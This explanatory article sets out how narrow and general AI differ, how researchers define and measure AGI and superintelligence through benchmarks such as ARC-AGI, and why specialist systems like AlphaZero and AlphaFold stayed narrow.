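# General-purpose and narrow AI, and why language models became the main route toward superintelligence

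## What is the difference between narrow and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, and these machines vary greatly in how many such things they can do. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. It cannot play draughts or explain in words why it moved a bishop. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write letters, translate, explain tax rules and program computers, but it does these things unevenly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users of such models get a correct answer to one question, then a confident mistake on another that looks much the same. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged".

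Narrow AI, such as the chess engine Stockfish, is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. A narrow AI for a named domain, such as chess or protein structure, is also called a specialist system. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, whether or not it reaches human level at them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. People disagree about where AGI and superintelligence begin, mainly because they compare AI with different humans on different tasks.

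### How these systems learn

Most modern AI, whether narrow or general, uses neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers (representing a chess position or a photograph, for example) into another (an estimate of who is winning, or a label for the photograph). The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are called parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Training sets their values. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. What the network learns about good chess or good style is stored in its parameters, not in rules written by a programmer.

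A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains the model to predict a very large body of data. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers now also train these models on images and sound.

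Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it doesn't need correct answers to copy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe it as a cycle of observation, action and reward, in which the learner learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. In chess, the reward can simply be one point for a win. Developers of language models now add a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

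### Depth and breadth

The chess engine Stockfish doesn't fit sensibly on a single scale of intelligence. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead use two dimensions: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how many tasks it covers. They combine the two in a grid, with examples that date from September 2023 and placements they call approximate.

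| Level | Depth required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | none yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
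| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet (superintelligence) |

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, does that one job better than the world's top scientists, so it is classed with Stockfish as a narrow system at the highest performance level. The language models of 2023 could handle a wide range of tasks, but at a low level of performance. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers of English. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills, because no developer could prepare a system for every use in advance.

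Language models appear twice in the grid because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so a model's breadth depends on that standard. The same model was broad when the standard was an unskilled human and narrow when it was a competent adult, a level the model reached for short essays and simple code but not for mathematics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the models of 2023 already were AGI, since they could discuss almost anything and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that generality must come with performance, and that a model that can attempt any calculation but isn't reliably right does not yet perform well enough.

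Models have improved a great deal since then. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI, by which it means roughly the Competent level of the grid. Some researchers doubt that such a threshold makes sense while abilities are so jagged, because there is no single quantity to track. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers a partial answer. If AGI means expert performance on all tasks, the definition still works when abilities are jagged, because a system falls short as long as some tasks remain. But jaggedness makes it harder to estimate how far away AGI is. A system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what makes up the other 20 percent.

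Sorting AI systems into only narrow and general is also rather coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels above zero. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the ability even to closely related tasks. A G.2 system masters a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. A G.3 system works across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. A G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system covers all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at G.3.

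The finer scale is useful for cases like the fully self-driving car, which Morris and colleagues would class as narrow AI, alongside AlphaGo, even though driving combines route planning, obstacle avoidance and obeying traffic rules. But five levels are still coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 are both rated G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a browser and carry out longer sequences of actions. Words such as "master" and "successfully operate" also leave open how well a system has to perform before a domain counts. Morris and colleagues settle that question, at least in principle, before they count domains.

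### General systems and general methods

Generality can belong to a trained system or to the method that trained it. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm was general enough to learn chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. Neural-network training is a still more general method, since it can produce spam filters, face recognisers and AlphaFold, but each of these systems is narrow. If a laboratory shows that one algorithm can master fifty games, it has evidence of a general method, but it would need one trained model that plays all fifty as evidence of a general system.

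Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction in discussing AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that achieves the highest possible average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. Computers can only approximate AIXI. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure. A fair comparison with a trained model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. They add that a more specialised algorithm, such as the one that trains large language models, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set widens.

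Language models blur the distinction a little. They can do a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. To that extent, a finished model is a method for learning further tasks, though what it learns this way is lost with the prompt unless someone stores it.

### Where the terms come from

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Shane Legg, one of its co-authors and later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book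 title, and the book's definition includes the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the opposite term, "narrow AI", for programs that perform one useful function that once required human intelligence.

Writers sometimes use the older phrase "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and literally understands. A computer could do every office job in the world without confirming this thesis, which concerns what goes on inside the machine. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness and understanding out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness.

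### What companies and the law mean by "general"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's definition, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's definition is stricter because systems must outperform people, not just match them. It also requires autonomy, so a model that answered brilliantly but needed a person to direct every step would not qualify. Finally, it counts tasks by their economic value. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, and that legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from ever producing economic value.

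Neither company says which human it has in mind. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that it could be the best person at each task, someone picked at random or an average of humanity. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues use people who already have the skill. The choice matters because a model that drafts contracts better than most adults may draft them worse than most lawyers.

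The definition of AGI can also have financial consequences. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and they warn that such a contractual threshold may reward delay and vagueness. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps AGI at the centre of the company's mission but does not define it.

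The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models without comparing them to humans. Under Article 3(63), which the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces for German companies, such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many other systems or applications. The article exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example. The definition requires breadth but sets no skill level beyond "competently", so a model can meet it while remaining far from what anyone would call AGI.

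### Superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman at some. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain, and getting better at Go or protein structure prediction would not change that.

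Genewein and colleagues also set a higher bar for performance than Morris and colleagues, who define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every individual human over a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. As a concrete benchmark, they suggest tens of thousands of specialists, about the size of a whole research field, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably beat this group and take perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the group's technology because better tools make people more capable, and a group without that limit could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the task. A system at expert level in everything, but not above it, would fall between their AGI and their ASI, though they grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence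 as well.

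## How can generality be measured?

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence use terms like "most" cognitive tasks or "virtually all" domains, but there is no natural way to count tasks. Translating from French into German and from French into Dutch could count as one task or two, and filling in a tax return could count as one task or forty. Putting a number on generality requires deciding which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Morris and colleagues' grid leaves most of these decisions to whoever fills it in. Other researchers have made them explicitly, and their measures can rank the same systems very differently.

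### All computable tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn each part of it into mathematics. As in reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives observations and rewards. These come from an environment, which can stand for almost any game, puzzle or job. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins whenever it is right. The formula is

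$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, and μ is one environment. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

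The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it picks up simple patterns in many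 environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which attempts a usable substitute, therefore calls the original "only a theoretical definition".

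A less obvious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the reference machine. *Universal Intelligence* plays this down because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator program. But an environment's weight falls exponentially with program length, so a 20-bit translator can change it by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". The measure therefore does favour some tasks, and the choice of language determines which. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score only to give the idea of ever broader competence a formal footing. They mention that it could be restricted to tasks of human interest, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees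 that make the theory attractive.

### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, even where it is good evidence in a person. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have served for many other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in this way, with built-in knowledge or training data.

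He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The measure depends on the scope of tasks, how far each task departs from what the system already knows, and how much prior knowledge and experience the system needed. Suppose two people reach the same standard in Finnish, one after 300 hours of lessons and the other after 3,000. They would get the same exam mark, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, unless she had grown up speaking Estonian, a closely related language.

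For many purposes, only the test score matters. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays need not care how many X-rays it was trained on. Chollet accepts this when the task is the goal, and objects only when people expect a system to handle situations its makers did not plan for. Learning efficiency is also hard to measure in a language model, because experimenters would need to know what the model had already seen, and developers rarely publish their training data in full.

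*Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. Much of the disagreement about today's models arises because some people use "general" to mean able to learn quickly, while others use it to mean able to do many things.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical research on which human test scores correlate.

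| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which includes retelling a story after a delay or sticking to a user's corrections in later sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't measure professional know-how or predict which jobs AI could do.

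Tests designed for people may not suit machines, however. A vocabulary test is informative about a person because people with large vocabularies tend to have other abilities too. A model trained on a large share of the written record could have a large vocabulary without those other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a model can't use a strength in one to compensate for a weakness in another. But they weight abilities equally, so reaction speed and similar skills still count as much as reasoning.

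Then there is the adding up. A system with nine scores of 90 and one score of 0 has an arithmetic mean of 81, which looks close to human. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average wrongly lets a strength pay for a missing faculty, and replaces it with a family of averages:

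$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The s values are the scores on the n abilities, and the exponent p controls how far high scores can offset low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

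A single zero would make the result 0 for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5 therefore has a reported geometric mean of 16 when it should be 0, and that 16 depends heavily on the replacement value. A value a million times smaller would have given 4. The final scores are less sensitive to this choice, but they are severe by design. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get a final score of about 38 percent.

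Whether that is too harsh depends on what the system is for. A human colleague or a database can make up for an assistant's poor memory, so the ordinary average is a fair guide to its usefulness, but a system meant to replace the colleague has to remember things itself.

### A common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language models, using published scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. It covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main set, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and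 graduate-level science.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Krakauer's main set, this combination captured 90 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. Part of this is progress over time, since newer models are better at everything. When he subtracted the improvement that each model's release date would predict, the share fell to 77 percent. He compares this with a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66 percent across 591 models. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

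The evidence for a "fall" is weaker. The factor's share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent among those from the following six months, but each figure is based on seven models. Among later models that reason at length before answering, the share was 64 percent, but Krakauer had only four such models and four benchmarks, and he says the data can't confirm a second factor.

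He also argues that models trade one skill for another underneath the common factor, because removing it turns most correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24. But the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that nearly cancel out for every model. If those remainders vary about equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively may be informative.

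A strong common factor means that the models rank in roughly the same order on every test, but it doesn't show that their abilities are broad. Chess engines tested on openings, middlegames and endgames would probably have a strong common factor too, even though they can only play chess. Language models could also show this pattern for reasons other than a general ability, since they share much of their training data and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

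Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds a common factor into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with capability. It fits all of these numbers to published results. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, provided that results from other models link their tests. Genewein and colleagues call the technique benchmark stitching and consider it a sound basis for extrapolation.

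The drawback is that the index assumes one number per model is enough. Krakauer's results suggest that this is a decent approximation for text benchmarks, but a model that is excellent at code and very poor with images may get the same middling number as one that is mediocre at both. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at 167. The units are arbitrary and no value on the scale corresponds to human ability, so the index can track progress but can't show when AGI has arrived.

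### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to colour in every enclosed shape, or to slide each object until it meets a wall. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. The puzzles rely only on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet considers close to innate in people. Memorised facts should help little, because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle.

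ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the puzzles harder for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24 percent of a private set that people solve with ease. Fourati cites a score of about 18 percent for GPT-5 Pro and argues that the new measure is supported because GPT-5's coherence score, 24 percent, is close to it. But the two percentages are on unrelated scales, and they would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

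Scores on these tests also go out of date quickly. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Claude Opus 5* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In March the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the still puzzles with small interactive worlds. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of these worlds. The best model at release scored 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

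On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model got 62.7 percent with the Foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Context is the text available to a model when it chooses a move. The record of earlier moves grows during a long game, and software has to decide what to keep, shorten or drop. If it drops what the model learned about a button, the model has to learn it again.

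The foundation uses the 62.7 percent figure for comparisons with other models, which is the right choice for that purpose. The 99.9 percent figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's product can do with the support the company designed for it. Krakauer makes a similar point about people, whose most impressive thinking has depended on writing and other tools for thousands of years.

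Neither percentage measures efficiency in Chollet's full sense. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. It could also mean that developers have trained them on many similar games, which produces the kind of skill Chollet set out to exclude.

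### Has AGI arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly believes that it has. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes the model as having saturated ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which produced the 99.9 percent figure, says that it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A system that fails puzzles ordinary people find easy lacks something that people have, so failure is strong evidence against calling it AGI, but success removes only that objection. An afternoon of unfamiliar games doesn't test whether a model will remember next month what it learned today, the ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is one of their co-authors and a long-standing critic of language models, also disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

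More test results may not settle whether current systems are AGI. Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that they are, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against rival families of definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of generality, human psychological tests or efficient learning. Under the economic definition, the result was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results might now change the conclusion for efficient learning, but would not obviously change the one for psychological tests, which also cover memory and perception.

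Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Tools count as resources, so on this view GPT-6 Astra's two scores don't conflict, because they belong to different conditions. Majumdar also sets out to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This is a problem mainly for yes-or-no verdicts. Replacing 1 percent of the tasks in a test can move the average score by at most one percentage point, so such a small change can alter the verdict only for a system already close to the pass mark.

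The same paper also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem also applies to whether a program ever crashes, and engineers handle that problem by testing the program on many cases and accepting some remaining doubt.

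## Why did game-playing and other specialist systems not become general?

Researchers have tried to build general problem solvers since the first years of AI. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A user described a problem as a starting state, a goal and a list of operators, which are steps that turn one state into another. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If it could not apply that operator yet, it set itself the smaller goal of reaching a state where it could. People often plan journeys this way. Someone who wants to take a train to Lyon needs a ticket first, so getting the ticket becomes a smaller goal.

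Nothing in this procedure is specific to one subject, so in principle it could solve any problem that someone had put into the right logical form. It suited proofs in logic and geometry, which are already close to that form. For anything else, a person had to write the description by hand and do much of the thinking in the process, deciding which facts mattered, which steps were possible and which differences each step helped with. Nobody knew how to write such a description for running a business. Even with a good description, larger problems took far too long, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length.

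In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers gave programs a great deal of knowledge about one subject. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, used hundreds of these rules to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to check that customers' computer orders included all the necessary parts.

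Expert systems could be very useful within their subject, but they were brittle. When a case fell outside the rules, the program had no common sense to fall back on and often gave no warning. Expert systems were also hard to extend, since every new subject required new interviews and new rules, which could conflict with the old ones. The Stanford researchers reused the part of MYCIN that applied the rules, but they had to replace all the information about bacteria.

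### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also combined a reusable procedure with hand-made knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the design it shared with later programs such as the 2016 version of Stockfish. These programs look ahead through possible moves and replies and score the positions they reach, using a weighted sum of features chosen by chess experts, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. They skip any line of play that they can prove is no better than one they have already found. Looking ahead works for many games, but a scoring formula that relies on features such as king safety can't be used for Go, which has no kings.

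Nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring Go positions, and a Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions from human games and from playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, also dropped assumptions that only suited Go, such as that rotating the board leaves a position equivalent.

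AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both are random guesses at first. Before each move in training, the program improves on the network's estimates by running 800 simulations. Each simulation plays forward from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimated result to the running average for every move that led there.

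The program chooses moves within a simulation by a formula. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version used in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which is similar. Slightly simplified, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the probability the network gave it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. After 100 tries, a move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1.25 if the search has never tried it, but 0.05 if it has tried it 24 times. The search therefore explores moves it has rarely tried early on and later concentrates on those with good results.

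After the simulations, the program calculates how often it tried each move. These proportions, π, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at the opponent's replies. The program uses them to choose a move and continues, playing both sides, until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

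The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third, weighted by a small constant λ, discourages large parameters. The network gradually learns to guess immediately what previously took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds even better moves.

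Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, also reached a superhuman level in shogi and Go.

Silver and colleagues started each game's network from random parameters, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the shogi network cannot play Go well. The networks' inputs and outputs also differ, because the designers encoded positions and moves according to each game's rules. Training rewarded the shogi network only for winning at shogi, not for storing what it learned in a form that would help with another game.

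AlphaZero's search also needs the rules, to work out which moves are legal, what position follows each one and when the game is over. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in the search with a learned model. One part of the network turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part predicts how a move will change the hidden state and what reward will follow, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The hidden state does not have to describe the board, as long as it leads to the right predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

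This made the method more general, but MuZero still had to practise in the real game, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the score. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Longer searches kept improving its play in Go, just as they did for AlphaZero, which had the perfect rules, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

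### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that transformed protein structure prediction in 2020, learned from laboratory results rather than by practising a game. A protein's folded shape helps explain what it does, but finding a single structure by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that structures were known for around 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

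Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold uses the sequences of related proteins and any known structures similar to the one it has to predict. *Starting at Go* explains that the related sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart along the chain. If one becomes larger, for example, the other may need to become smaller to keep the fit. Similar known structures, called templates, give the prediction a starting point. AlphaFold combines these clues into estimates of how each pair of amino acids is related, refines the estimates repeatedly and turns them into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms.

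DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the entries by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, while the next-best group in the comparison averaged 0.74. On the 23 targets for which known structures were least helpful, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61. In most cases, AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

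AlphaFold has no ability in unrelated fields such as contract law. It relies on evolutionary clues that exist because related organisms carry variants of the same protein, and it had correct answers to learn from because biologists had spent decades determining structures. It outputs a set of coordinates, so a user can't even ask it what a protein does. A team that wanted an AlphaFold for contracts could borrow ideas from its design but would need new data, a new definition of a correct answer, and a newly trained network.

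### Training in many environments

By 2016 some researchers thought that agents stayed narrow because they trained on too few tasks. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced a platform that let an agent use almost any computer program as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Agents at the time usually started each task from scratch and pressed keys at random through tens of millions of trials. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar programs quickly. Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, wrote that environments and computation had replaced fixed data sets as AI's "strategic battleground".

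OpenAI found it easier to collect programs for Universe than to measure how well agents did in them. Universe launched with 1,000 browser games, but only 100 had a reward function, the code that scores an agent's performance. OpenAI had to train another neural network to read scores off the screen. On some web tasks, agents pressing keys at random hardly ever succeeded, so they had almost nothing to learn from until they were given recordings of people to copy. OpenAI reported successes on individual games, including a fast version of Pong, and promised to test later whether agents could transfer what they learned between tasks.

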